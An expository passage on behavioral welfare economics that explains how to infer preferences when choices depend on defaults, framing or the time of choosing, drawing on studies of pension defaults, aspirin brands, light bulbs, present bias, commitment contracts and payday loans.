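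Bernheim's later view makes the gaps easier to accept. He now thinks that people probably have no overall ranking and weigh up the different sides of their lives only when they have to choose or answer a question. The weights may change with the context, so two conflicting choices could both be sound judgements. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) responds to criticisms from Sugden, who would replace this kind of welfare analysis with an analysis of people's opportunities.

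Another objection is that somebody has to decide which details belong to an option and which belong to the frame. If every detail belonged to the option, each option would be available in only one situation, so choices would never conflict, but they would give a planner no guidance either. Bernheim and Rangel propose asking which details would change if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the option. The time at which the person decides belongs to the frame, because the planner would now be making the decision.

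This test is sensible for cars, but it can go wrong when people care about the act of choosing, as the man who splits money equally to avoid guilt does. His guilt comes from choosing, so a planner following the test would leave it out of the description of the options. His choices then rank the equal split first without any conflict, although he might be happier if a planner imposed the unequal one. Bernheim and Rangel reply that a designer can describe the options differently and still use P*, and that doing so at least shows where two analysts disagree. That is true, but the analysts still need some other way to settle the disagreement.

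P* can also go wrong when a person makes the same mistake every time, because the mistake then looks like an unambiguous choice. Bernheim responds by asking whether any possible situation would lead the person to choose differently. He imagines a man named Norman who never orders salad, and an economist who says that Norman really prefers salad but avoids it out of habit. If no setting could break the habit, Bernheim would not say that Norman would be better off with salad by his own judgement. He thinks such theories usually seem plausible because the theorist has not considered enough settings. For instance, voters may favour the first name on every ballot, but they might not do so if the list had only two names, or if two names were placed on a screen so that neither position had an advantage.

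This is a reasonable demand to make of someone who claims to know better than Norman. But a designer's limited record may not include the undistorted setting. In Rubinstein and Salant's example, a person reports two different rankings that both put b above a, although their assumption about mistakes implies that the person prefers a to b. Discarding either report would still leave b above a. The designer would have to find another frame in which the person ranked the pair correctly, or rely on a model of the mistakes.

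### The case for models

Manzini and Mariotti take the second approach. As Bernheim describes their position, economists should write down a testable model of how people choose, work out what it implies for welfare, and use the result as long as the data are consistent with the model. In their own model, a person first drops whole categories of options that other categories overshadow, then picks her favourite from the rest. She might skip the vegetarian page of a menu and then choose the steak. If she never orders the risotto when steak is available, P* ranks steak above risotto. But in their model she never compared the two, and may well like the risotto more.

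Bernheim objects that passing such tests is not enough, because models with opposite implications for welfare can predict the same choices. In his example, two economists agree that people consider only the options that score above a threshold on u, then take the one that scores highest on s. One economist thinks that u measures how good an option is and s how noticeable it is, so people take the most noticeable of the good options. The other thinks that u measures how noticeable an option is and s how good it is, so people take the best of the noticeable ones. We cannot tell which economist is right by observing people's choices. Likewise, the diner's habit of skipping the vegetarian page could itself be a preference.

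This is the problem of the cake lover and the cake hater again, and it applies to any method that relies on a model. Bernheim doesn't rule models out, but he would expect any good evidence for a model from outside the choices to also show which choices to discard. For example, if someone settles for "good enough" only when there are more than two options, a designer could keep just the choices from pairs and apply P* to those. I think the two sides differ mostly in what they do when there is little evidence. Manzini and Mariotti would use the best surviving model, while Bernheim would leave the options unranked.

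### Counting departures from a ranking

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, make use of how often a person chooses each option, which P* ignores. They look for the ranking that comes closest to the person's choices. For each choice, they count how many available options a candidate ranking places above the chosen one. These are the options that would have to swap places with it to make the choice fit. The total for a ranking P is

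Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P places above a)

where f(A, a) is the share of observations in which the person chose a from menu A. The ranking with the lowest total is the swaps preference, and its total is the swaps index, which measures how inconsistent the choices are. Taking the worst of ten options adds nine swaps, while taking the second best adds only one.

One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows how far this can depart from P*:

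| Menu | Choice | Times out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | 45 |
| y, z | y | 45 |
| x, y, z | y | 5 |
| x, z | z | 5 |

The ranking x, y, z needs one swap for each choice in the last two rows, 10 in total. The next best ranking, y, z, x, needs 45, so the swaps preference is x, y, z. But this person never chose x when z was available, so z P* x, which reverses the order of x and z. The two methods disagree because P* compares x and z using only the ten occasions when both were available, while the swaps method also uses the other ninety, when the person chose x over y or y over z.

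Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds the true preference if, for every pair of options, the person chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one across all the menus that contain both, and strictly more often if the pair ever appears on its own. Any ranking other than the true one has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them affects only the menus that contain both, and because the person chooses the better one at least as often, the total number of swaps cannot rise. Repeating this leads to the true ranking. If the data include every menu, every other ranking requires more swaps.

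The logit choice rule meets this condition, as do models in which people occasionally pick at random. The choices in the table don't meet it, because they would require x to be better than y, y better than z and z better than x. The theorem therefore can't show that the swaps preference is right for those choices.

The condition also fails when people overlook good options, as Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge, and when one distorting frame is much more common than the others. If the satisficer who really preferred c to a shopped mostly on Fridays, the swaps method would rank a first. P* would leave a and c unranked, which is less informative but not wrong.

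Hiroki Nishimura's transitive core, from 2014, is more cautious than the swaps method. It starts from pairwise comparisons that may not be transitive, and ranks x above y only if x beats every option that y beats, and beats or ties with every option that y ties with. Suppose a woman likes sweet coffee but cannot taste a difference of one spoonful of sugar. She is indifferent between one spoonful and two, and between two and three, but she prefers three to one. The transitive core ranks three above two because three beats one while two only ties with it, and ranks two above one because two ties with three while one loses to it. P* cannot rank either pair, since she would willingly take either cup.

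Like P*, the transitive core can leave options unranked, and it ignores how often the person makes each choice. Apesteguia and Ballester note that it too can contradict the swaps preference. In the table above, the transitive core ranks y over x because y also beats z and x does not, even though the person took x over y 45 times.

All three methods need a record of one person choosing from many menus, but an employer who changes the default for new staff usually has only one choice from each worker.

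## Inferring preferences in a mixed population from choices under different defaults

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an employer in this position, a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its pension default in April 1998. Staff who started before the change joined the plan only if they signed up. Those who started later joined automatically, paying in 3% of their salary, unless they opted out. Goldin and Reck (2018) use the firm's records in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* to study what the employees wanted. In their sample, 49.1% of employees enrolled when they had to sign up, and 85.9% when enrollment was automatic.

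If we infer preferences directly from choices, we conclude that about half the staff want a pension under one default and nearly all want one under the other. Bernheim and Rangel's P* doesn't help much, because it doesn't rank the options for people whose choices change with the default, and the firm can't tell who those people are.

### People who choose against the default

An employee who signs up under the opt-in rule has chosen against the default, so she would presumably also have stayed in the plan if the firm had enrolled her automatically. She is a consistent chooser who wants to enrol. Similarly, someone who opts out of automatic enrolment would probably not have signed up under the old rule, and wants to stay out. The preference of an employee who goes along with the default is harder to infer, because she may want that option or may simply have done nothing.

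Goldin and Reck need four assumptions to turn this reasoning into an estimate:

- Frame separability: the default does not change which option a person prefers.
- Frame exogeneity: the people who faced one default would, as a group, have chosen like the others if they had faced the other default. Assigning people to defaults at random guarantees this.
- The consistency principle: anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
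- Frame monotonicity: the default pulls everyone it affects in the same direction, so nobody enrols only when enrolment is *not* the default.

Let Y(0) be the share of staff who enrol under the opt-in rule and Y(1) the share who enrol under the opt-out rule. Under the opt-in rule, the only people who enrol are consistent choosers who want the pension, so they make up Y(0) of the staff. Under the opt-out rule, the only people who leave are consistent choosers who don't want it, so they make up 1 − Y(1). These two shares come from different employees, but we can add them because the two groups are alike. Consistent choosers are therefore Y(0) + 1 − Y(1) of the staff, and among them

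share who want to enrol = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

For the pension data, the denominator is 0.491 + 0.141 = 0.632, so 63.2% of the employees are consistent choosers. Dividing 0.491 by 0.632 gives 0.777, so 77.7% of the consistent choosers want to enrol.

There is some evidence for the assumptions. Separability would fail if employees took the default as advice from the firm. But employees who had joined under the old rule did not move their contributions to the new default rate, as they might have if they thought the firm recommended it. Employees who started before and after the change were also similar in pay, age, sex and race. Monotonicity cannot be checked directly with one choice per person, but it would be false if automatic enrolment had lowered participation in any group. Goldin and Reck find that participation rose in every group they can observe.

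Suppose that monotonicity fails and 10% of the staff always do the opposite of the default. They sign up under one rule and opt out under the other, so the formula counts them once as people who want the pension and once as people who don't. Without them, 39.1% of the staff consistently want to enrol and 4.1% consistently don't, so the true share of consistent choosers who want the pension is about 91%. People who defy the default pull the estimate towards a half, so if there are any, the true share is higher than 77.7%.

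### What the other employees want

The remaining 36.8% of employees follow the default, and the formula gives no information about their preferences. If none of them want a pension, 49.1% of the whole staff do. If all of them want one, the figure is 85.9%. The four assumptions identify only this range. (Averaging the two enrolment rates, to get 67.5%, may look like a neutral compromise, but it amounts to assuming that exactly half of the default followers want to enrol.)

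To get a narrower answer, a designer has to assume something about how default followers' preferences compare with those of consistent choosers. The simplest assumption is that they are the same, which would mean 77.7% of all employees want to enrol, but the pension data count against it. Employees who earned over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent choosers than those who earned under $20,000. Consistent choosers in the higher-paid group were also about 41 points more likely to want the pension than those in the lower-paid group. If the same pattern holds between individuals, default followers are less likely to want the pension than consistent choosers, and the figure for all employees is at most 77.7%.

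Goldin and Reck then try two ways of getting a single number. In the first, they group the staff by pay, age, sex and race, and assume that within each group the default followers want the same things as the consistent choosers. Low-paid employees make up more of the default followers than of the consistent choosers, so their preferences get more weight. This gives 70.9% for the followers and 75.0% for the whole staff. These estimates would be too high if, say, people who are good with money are both keener on pensions and less swayed by defaults than colleagues of the same age and pay.

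The other is a model of bounded rationality, in which people think about the choice only when enough is at stake. Each employee has some gain from enrolling, which may be negative, and follows the default unless the gain or loss is large enough to justify the effort of making an active decision. The people who follow the default are therefore those who don't mind much either way. Goldin and Reck assume that gains follow a bell curve within each demographic group and that deciding takes the same effort for everyone in a group.

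We can see roughly how this works by treating the whole staff as one group. The gain exceeds the cost for 49.1% of employees, and the loss exceeds the cost for 14.1%. Only one shape of bell curve fits both figures, and about 70% of it lies above zero. The followers are in the middle of the curve, on either side of zero, so their preferences are more evenly split. Goldin and Reck use a separate curve for each group and estimate that 56.1% of the followers and 69.2% of the whole staff want to enrol.

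| Assumption | Default followers who want to enrol | All staff who want to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| The first three assumptions, without monotonicity | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| All four assumptions | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Followers are no keener than consistent choosers | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| Followers want the same as consistent choosers | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| The same, but only within groups of similar people | 70.9% | 75.0% |
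| People follow the default when little is at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

More data of the same kind would not show which row is right. The standard error of the 75.0% estimate is only 0.8 points, but it measures uncertainty from the limited number of employees and leaves out doubt about whether similar people want similar things.

### Making some people less sensitive to the default

A designer who can run an experiment can find out what some of the default followers want. Goldin and Reck propose using a "decision quality instrument", which changes how easily the default sways people without changing what they prefer. A shorter opt-out form could weaken the default's influence, while a tight deadline or having to memorise a ten-digit number while choosing could strengthen it.

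They illustrate this with made-up figures for an internet company that asks customers whether it may use their data for advertising. Suppose the company randomly gives some customers a simpler settings page.

| | Ordinary page | Simpler page |
|---|---|---|
| Agree when they must opt in | 40% | 45% |
| Agree when they must opt out | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent choosers | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent choosers who want to share data | 40% | 45% |

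The bottom two rows come from applying the earlier reasoning to each page separately. The simpler page turns another 20% of customers into consistent choosers, but adds only 5% to those who consistently agree to share their data. So of the customers whom the page affected, 5/20, or 25%, want to share. In symbols, let C be the proportion of customers who are consistent choosers and W the proportion who consistently agree to share their data, with a subscript of 0 for the ordinary page and 1 for the simpler one. Then

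proportion of affected customers who want to share = (W₁ − W₀) / (C₁ − C₀)

The company can work out W and C from the totals for each page, without knowing which customers the page affected.

Under the ordinary page, 53% of consistent choosers want to share their data, but a company would be wrong to conclude that most customers do, because those who follow the default are much more protective of their privacy. With the simpler page, only 5% of customers still follow the default, so between 45% and 50% of all customers want to share.

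This requires that the simpler page makes nobody *more* sensitive to the default, and that it doesn't affect what customers want. A page that also reassured customers about the company's honesty might change what they want. The 25% also applies only to the customers the page affected. That figure is enough to decide whether the simpler page is worth building, but a weaker instrument would leave many followers whose preferences the company could only guess by extrapolating. The pension data contain no such instrument, though Goldin and Reck suggest that an employer could create one by offering financial counselling to randomly chosen staff.

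### Which default to choose

When a designer picks a default, the default followers matter most, because consistent choosers end up with the same option either way. If opting out has no downside, the choice of default affects only the followers. *Which Way To Nudge?* (Goldin, 2015) concludes that a designer who wants as many people as possible to get what they prefer should choose the default that most of the followers prefer.

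Common rules of thumb don't account for what followers want. Thaler and Sunstein suggested choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of, or the option that a majority chooses under either default. If we assume monotonicity, everyone who opts out is a consistent chooser, so minimising opt-outs favours whichever option most consistent choosers want, even if every follower wants the other one. The majority rule has the same flaw, because a majority will choose an option that isn't the default only if most consistent choosers want it.

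Goldin gives the example of a sandwich shop that offers each customer a free apple or orange, with room for only one basket near the till. Suppose the owner tries three arrangements on 1,000 customers each. Customers take 825 oranges when the oranges are in front, 525 when the apples are in front, and 600 when both baskets are equally far away. Most customers take an orange under every arrangement. Putting the oranges in front also leads to fewer opt-outs, with only 17.5% of customers passing over the fruit in front, compared with 52.5% when the apples are there.

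By the earlier reasoning, 52.5% of customers consistently want oranges and 17.5% consistently want apples, which leaves 30% who take whichever fruit is in front. If the customers who saw both baskets at the same distance chose what they wanted, 60% of all customers want oranges. Consistent choosers make up 52.5 points of that 60%, and followers make up the other 7.5. So only a quarter of the followers want oranges and the rest want apples, which means the shop should put the apples in front. Then 92.5% of customers get the fruit they prefer, compared with 77.5% if the oranges are in front.

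The answer depends heavily on the neutral arrangement. If 70% of customers really want oranges, then 58% of the followers do, and the oranges should go in front after all. Neutral arrangements can also be hard to find. Goldin points out that when an employer removes the pension default and asks everyone to choose, a new employee may still see having no pension as the status quo. Someone who had a pension in their last job may instead see having one as the status quo.

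Without a neutral arrangement, a designer can match default followers to consistent choosers with the same observed traits, which can also reverse the recommendation. In another of Goldin's invented examples, automatic enrolment in a pension raises participation from 56% to 66% among graduates, who are 60% of the staff, and from 16% to 76% among everyone else. Overall, 57% of consistent choosers want to enrol. But non-graduates make up 80% of the default followers, and only 40% of non-graduate consistent choosers want to enrol. If followers want the same as consistent choosers with the same education, 44.4% of followers want to enrol, and the opt-in rule is better.

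At Madrian and Shea's firm, matching and the bounded rationality model both imply that most followers want to enrol, which supports automatic enrolment. The support is weaker under the bounded rationality model, which puts the share at 56.1%, and the four assumptions alone don't settle whether most followers want to enrol. Comparing the number of people who want each option also ignores how much each person gains or loses. If opting out is a real nuisance, the consistent choosers matter as well, because some of them have to fill in the form.

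### Mistakes that both defaults leave in place

All of these estimates rely on the consistency principle, which fails if people make the same mistake under both defaults. Comparing the two defaults can't reveal such a mistake. Suppose a third of the employees who opt out do so only because they give too much weight to having the money now. Then 4.7% of the staff consistently refuse a pension they would be better off with. The share of consistent choosers who are better off enrolling rises from 77.7% to 85.1%, and the share of all staff could be as high as 90.6%, which is outside the range the four assumptions gave.

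Goldin and Reck find a pattern that might reflect such a bias. Most consistent choosers who were under 30 and earned less than $20,000 did not want the pension. But they may have had a good reason, because employees could keep the firm's matching contributions only if they stayed for two years. Across demographic groups, the share who wanted to enrol closely tracked the share who were still at the firm two years later. This makes it more likely that they had a good reason, but it doesn't rule out bias, since people who change jobs often may also be more inclined to spend now.

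### Experts as a benchmark

One way to detect a shared mistake is to study people who are unlikely to make it. A packet of 100 Bayer aspirin cost $6.29 at the American pharmacy chain CVS in 2013, while the chain's own brand, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, cost $1.99. Shoppers who pay the difference may get something for it, such as reassurance, or they may wrongly believe that Bayer works better. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) looked at what people who know about medicines buy for themselves.

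They used purchase records from 2004 to 2011 for a panel of American households that scanned the barcodes of their shopping, and surveyed panel members about their jobs and their knowledge of headache remedies. The average respondent could identify 59% of the active ingredients in well-known brands, while pharmacists could identify 89%. On average, households bought national brands of headache remedy 26% of the time, compared with only 9% for pharmacists.

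Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that a brand is worth the same to informed and uninformed shoppers, so that they can treat the gap between the two groups' choices as a measure of the uninformed shoppers' mistakes. Pharmacists might differ from other shoppers in other ways, so the comparison adjusts for income and other demographics, and for the chain, region and quarter in which people shopped. Households whose main shopper was a pharmacist or physician were still 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand. Working in health care did not make people more likely to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda, which suggests that health workers are not simply thriftier. Occupation made little difference among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and believed that store brands were just as safe.

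The assumption could still fail if believing in a brand makes the drug work better. Brand names have placebo effects on pain, so a shopper who learns that Bayer is ordinary aspirin may lose some of the relief she was paying for.

Chefs bought store brands of salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average household. But across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. So for most groceries, the comparison with experts gives little reason to think that people who buy the more expensive national brand are making a mistake.

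This approach would be much harder to apply to pensions. Two people with a headache want roughly the same thing from an aspirin, but a financial adviser and a 25-year-old clerk who expects to leave her job within a year can have good reasons to save differently. The clerk might be worse off if she copied the adviser.

### Informing people and watching them choose again

A designer can avoid comparing different people by giving the same people new information and seeing whether they change their minds. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this with light bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs use about a quarter of the electricity of incandescent ones and last longer, but many Americans kept buying incandescents. Governments have subsidised compact fluorescents and banned incandescents, partly on the grounds that shoppers overlook running costs.

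In an online experiment, 1,533 participants from a nationally representative panel each had $10 to spend on either one fluorescent bulb or a pack of four incandescents. Most chose at 15 pairs of prices, read some information, and chose at the same prices again. One of these choices was carried out for real. The treatment group learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, while the control group read about topics such as trends in bulb sales.

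When the two packages cost the same, 77% of the treatment group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information raised the amount people would pay for it, relative to the incandescents, by an average of $2.30. This is small compared with a saving of $40, and many people still preferred incandescents after learning about the costs.

Allcott and Taubinsky treat the informed choices as people's true preferences and use them to evaluate a subsidy. With the first dollar of subsidy, 12.6% of buyers switch to the fluorescent bulb. Before they had the information, these buyers valued it at about $0.50 less than the incandescents. The information raised the valuations of people like them by $2.11, so on average they gain $1.61 from switching. The buyers who switch with the fourth dollar valued the fluorescent bulb at about $3.50 less, and the information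 raised their valuations by only $1.77, so on average they lose by switching. The best subsidy is about $3.

A ban makes everyone switch, including the 4.3% who chose incandescents even when they cost $10 more. The experiment could not measure how strongly these people preferred incandescents, so Allcott and Taubinsky assumed a value of $15, the typical answer when they asked people with such extreme preferences a hypothetical question. On this assumption, a ban costs consumers $0.44 per package sold, although consumers outside this group gain overall. The ban still causes a net loss if the assumed value is $12 or $20.

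Recording each person's valuation before and after they received the information mattered in this experiment. A simpler study would compare bulb sales with and without the information and calculate the price cut that would have had the same effect. Here, that would have been about $0.94, less than half of the $2.11 by which the relevant buyers changed their valuations. Total sales can mislead whenever people make mistakes of different sizes. If some buyers overvalue a bulb and others undervalue it, informing them all might leave sales unchanged even though many had been buying the wrong one.

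Information may also fail to correct some mistakes. For example, people might give too little weight to savings that arrive in many small amounts, even after seeing the total. In a rough calculation, Allcott and Taubinsky assume that a large group of participants have an additional bias of this kind, and find that the ban then *benefits* consumers by $1.22 per package.

They also ran an experiment in the shops of a large home improvement chain, randomly giving some customers information and some a subsidy. The information had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs people bought, and the results make an effect of more than about 5 percentage points unlikely. Customers may already have known about running costs from information in the shop, in which case there was less of a mistake to correct and the case for a ban is weaker still. But a busy shop may have distracted them from what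 they were told. If so, they weren't fully informed when they chose, and their choices don't show what informed customers would want.

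## Choices that change with the time of choosing

An employee who cares too much about having money now may refuse a pension under either default, so comparing the two defaults won't reveal the mistake. Changing when the employee chooses might reveal it, because many people choose differently when the consequences are immediate than when they are delayed. If the employee's two choices conflict, the designer must decide which one reflects what the employee wants.

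### The quasi-hyperbolic model

Economists usually describe this pattern with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a model that David Laibson, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin popularised in the late 1990s. At time t, the person chooses the plan with the highest value of

Uₜ = u(cₜ) + β[δu(cₜ₊₁) + δ²u(cₜ₊₂) + …]

where c is what she consumes in each period and u is its utility. The discount factor δ reduces the value of a benefit by the same proportion for each further period of delay. Present bias means that β is below 1, which reduces the value of everything after the present by an additional fixed proportion.

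Suppose someone has β = 0.7 and δ = 1, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her when she receives it. If she can have $100 today or $130 next week, the later payment is worth only 0.7 × 130 = 91 to her, so she takes the $100. If the same payments are four and five weeks away, β applies to both, so they are worth 70 and 91 and she prefers the $130. But if she can reconsider in four weeks, she will switch to the $100. This is a choice reversal in which the frame is the date of choosing. It could not happen with β = 1, whatever the value of δ, because delaying both payments by four weeks would multiply their values by the same factor.

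Her behaviour also depends on whether she expects the switch. Economists write β̃ for the β that a person expects to have in future. A sophisticated chooser has β̃ = β and predicts her own behaviour correctly. A fully naive one has β̃ = 1 and expects to stick to her plans, and a partially naive one has a β̃ between β and 1. Four weeks before the first payment, the sophisticated chooser would pay up to 21 immediately to lock in the 130, because she values it at 91 and expects that she would otherwise take the payment she values at 70. The fully naive chooser would pay nothing, because she thinks she will wait for the 130 anyway.

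The same model can explain why Edna never got around to joining her retirement plan. Suppose that filling in the form takes 10 units of effort, and each day of delay loses her 1 unit of retirement income. With β = 0.7, joining today means a loss of 10, while joining tomorrow seems to mean a loss of only 0.7 × 11 = 7.7. If Edna is naive, every day she expects to join tomorrow, so she never joins. If she is sophisticated, she knows that tomorrow she will be tempted to wait again. She joins within four days, because she would accept a delay of four days, with a loss of 0.7 × 14 = 9.8, but not of five, with a loss of 0.7 × 15 = 10.5.

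A little naivety can keep her from ever joining. If Edna's β̃ is 0.72, she believes that from tomorrow she will put up with at most three more days of delay. So every day she expects to join within four days, finds that delay acceptable, and waits.

### Which choice should count

Suppose a designer can decide whether the woman with the two payments gets the 100 or the 130. Under the long-run standard, the designer sets β to 1 and leaves δ unchanged, so the 130 is better. She would choose the 130 herself at any date before the 100 is due. The same question of which self to serve arises in models of online platforms where each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self.

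The multi-self standard treats the person at each date as a separate self, and counts a change as an improvement only if it makes no self worse off. It doesn't rank the two payments, because on the day the 100 is due she prefers to take it. Bernheim and Rangel also find a flaw in the usual version, which assumes that each self cares only about the present and the future. Under that assumption, no change can improve on saving everything for the last day of life, even for someone with no present bias, because spending anything earlier would leave the last self with less.

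Their own relation P*, which ranks two options only if the person's choices between them never conflict, gives different results depending on which choices the designer includes. If every choice counts, including those that people make in stages, the test becomes very demanding. A plan C is then better than a plan D only if

u(c₁) + βδu(c₂) + (βδ)²u(c₃) + … > U₁(D)

where the left side applies β again for every period of delay. For a payment in five weeks to rank above 100 in four weeks, it would have to exceed 416, since 0.7⁵ × 416 is about 70. The threshold is so high because a sophisticated person may commit to the 100 even when a much larger payment is available. She may expect that, week by week, she would trade the larger payment for smaller and earlier ones.

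Bernheim and Rangel then consider only choices that people make in a single step, with full commitment. They prove that, for someone who can divide a fixed sum between periods as she likes, a plan is optimal if and only if it maximises U₁, her utility as she sees it in the first period.

Choices made in the first period take priority for a rather technical reason. Suppose that in week 1 a saver would like to move some spending from week 2 to week 3, but in week 2 she would object. If the old and new plans are identical in week 1, she can choose between them in either week, and her choices conflict. But if the new plan also changes her week 1 spending by a penny, she can choose between the plans only in week 1, because by week 2 that spending is already fixed. She chooses the new plan, and no later choice can contradict it.

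U₁ gives extra weight only to the first period, so if that period is short, the result is close to the long-run standard. Bernheim and Rangel show that a multi-self standard also leads to the same optimal plans if it allows for every attitude later selves might have towards the past. But the proof works only if the person can adjust her spending in small amounts. If she can choose only between 100 in four weeks and 130 in five, her choice in advance still conflicts with her choice on the day.

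### The case for choosing in the moment

A person may choose worse in advance than in the moment, even though she is calmer. Bernheim and Rangel point out that she may also understand less, because people may appreciate a need most accurately when it is immediate and concrete, and think about it too abstractly from a distance. For example, someone who orders Friday's lunch on Monday, straight after a large meal, may choose a small salad because she can't imagine being hungry.

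Asking her on Monday which choice should count doesn't settle the matter, because she would be answering as far ahead of the lunch as when she ordered. Nor can the designer count how often she takes each view, because the result depends on what is counted. She would choose the salad on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, so counting dates favours it. But people may decide about lunch mostly when they are hungry, so counting the situations they are usually in could favour the other choice. A rare situation can also be the one in which people choose best. Bernheim considers the rule of doing whatever the person would choose at the moment the planner acts. He finds it peculiar that the right policy should then depend on the planner's timetable, which the person may not know.

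Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, start from this uncertainty. Their planner doesn't know which frame reveals a person's true preferences, and weighs the frames much as a government weighs the interests of different people. In the example with two payments, locking in the 130 gains 30 on the long-run view and loses 9 on the view from the day itself. If the planner gives the long-run view a probability of p, the average gain is

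30p − 9(1 − p)

which is positive if p is above 23%. So the planner can favour the 130 while thinking that the long-run view is probably wrong. However, this calculation assumes that a unit of utility on one view is worth the same as a unit on the other, and the person's choices can't confirm that. Naik and Reck also show that a planner who is averse to this kind of uncertainty will value policies that are robust to it. A short waiting period before people can withdraw their savings, for instance, would do less harm than a ban if the view in the moment turned out to be right.

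### Measuring present bias with work

Knowing how large β is helps the designer, whatever standard they adopt. Some algorithms try to infer time inconsistency from ordinary behaviour, while economists mostly use experiments. Choices between amounts of money at different dates are a poor guide to β, because people who receive money today don't have to spend it today. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, therefore studied how people schedule unpleasant work, which they experience when they do it.

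In an experiment of this kind, participants decide in advance how to divide some tasks between two dates, and decide again when the first date arrives. Suppose a woman has 40 tasks, and the unpleasantness of a day's work rises with the square of the number of tasks. If δ = 1, she plans to do 20 on each date. On the first date, she chooses the number of tasks e₁ for that day and e₂ for the later one to minimise

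e₁² + βe₂²

which gives e₁ = βe₂. With β = 0.7, she now does about 16.5 tasks and leaves 23.5 for later. The designer can work backwards from these numbers, since 16.5/23.5 is about 0.7. The plan made in advance is essential here, because a person who does 16.5 tasks first might have wanted that split all along.

*Working over Time*, the published version, reports that participants showed very little time inconsistency over money but considerably more over work. Those who were more present-biased about work were also more likely to want a binding commitment. But the size of the bias may depend on the details of the experiment. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to take effect. Many experiments carry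 out only one of each participant's choices, picked at random, so they may understate the bias.

People can also postpone work because they turn out to have less time than they expected. Such surprises would cancel out over many participants if good and bad ones were equally common, but they would look like present bias if people were generally too optimistic about how much time they would have. Gibson separated the two explanations by looking at how people responded to information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with optimism. If optimism is the cause, reminding people how their last plan turned out may help more than restricting what they can do.

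### Impatience without any waiting

Economists have also often estimated β from how quickly a payment loses value as its delay gets longer. People tend to discount very heavily for short delays and much less for each additional month. The quasi-hyperbolic model can explain this as a large drop in value for any payment that isn't immediate, followed by a gentle decline. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) test another explanation, that people find delayed payments hard to value.

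In one experiment, 500 participants answered ordinary questions about delayed payments, and also versions that involved no delay. Instead of $50 in 12 months, a participant might value $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% each time and paid immediately. The correct answer is about $31, whatever the participant's attitude to waiting. But participants undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. Apparent impatience therefore fell as the number of steps rose, and this fall was 86% as strong as with real delays. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to the no-delay answers gave a β of 0.85.

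People who made larger errors in these calculations also tended to give similar answers about real delays, with a correlation of 0.34 between the two sets of answers. In a separate group of 645 people, those who were certain of their answers and gave the same answer when asked twice showed the pattern a tenth as strongly as the rest. Describing the payments or dates with complicated arithmetic made the pattern stronger.

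Some present bias remains in Enke and colleagues' data. When they moved both payments four to six months into the future, as in the example with 100 and 130, participants became somewhat more patient. Participants' uncertainty about their answers didn't predict this change, and the same change didn't appear in the questions without delays. This comparison therefore seems to isolate present bias, but the effect was much smaller than the other method had suggested.

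The distinction matters to the employer with the pension plan, because an employee who turns the plan down when she can't work out what it will be worth in 30 years doesn't have a conflict between her present and future selves. A clear explanation might be all she needs. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

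### Paying to restrict oneself

An estimate of β measures how far people depart from their plans, but not whether they regard this as an error. One test is to offer them a commitment, as with the woman who would give up 21 to lock in the 130. A person who wants to restrict her own later choices seems to endorse her earlier view.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) casts doubt on this test. In an experiment on gym attendance, 1,248 participants could take contracts that restricted their choices or penalised them for missing a target, with no financial reward for meeting it. Many took contracts to go to the gym more often, and their attendance rose. But about half of these people also took contracts to go *less* often. It is hard to see how one self-control problem could explain both choices.

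Carrera and colleagues also found little connection between taking a contract and separate measures of time inconsistency. Giving people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts, although greater awareness should have increased it. Some participants may have chosen carelessly or tried to please the experimenters. Such errors don't cancel out, because a person without a self-control problem should always refuse a contract that can only cost her money, so every mistaken acceptance looks like a wish for commitment.

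Commitments can also do harm when people want them for the right reason. *When Commitment Fails* describes a savings experiment in which low-income clients chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. They may have defaulted because the penalties they chose were too small to keep them to the plan.

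### What payday borrowers expect

Payday loans are small loans that are usually due on the borrower's next payday. A typical American loan costs $15 for every $100 borrowed over two weeks, an annual rate of 391%, and many people borrow again as soon as they have repaid. Critics say borrowers don't foresee that they will borrow again. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim with 1,205 customers at 41 branches of a large lender in Indiana.

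Allcott and colleagues first asked customers how likely they were to take out another payday loan in the next eight weeks. The average answer was 70%, and 74% of the control group went on to borrow. Inexperienced customers, who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, underestimated the probability by 20 percentage points. The 103 experts whom the researchers surveyed had predicted an average error of 30 points for borrowers as a whole.

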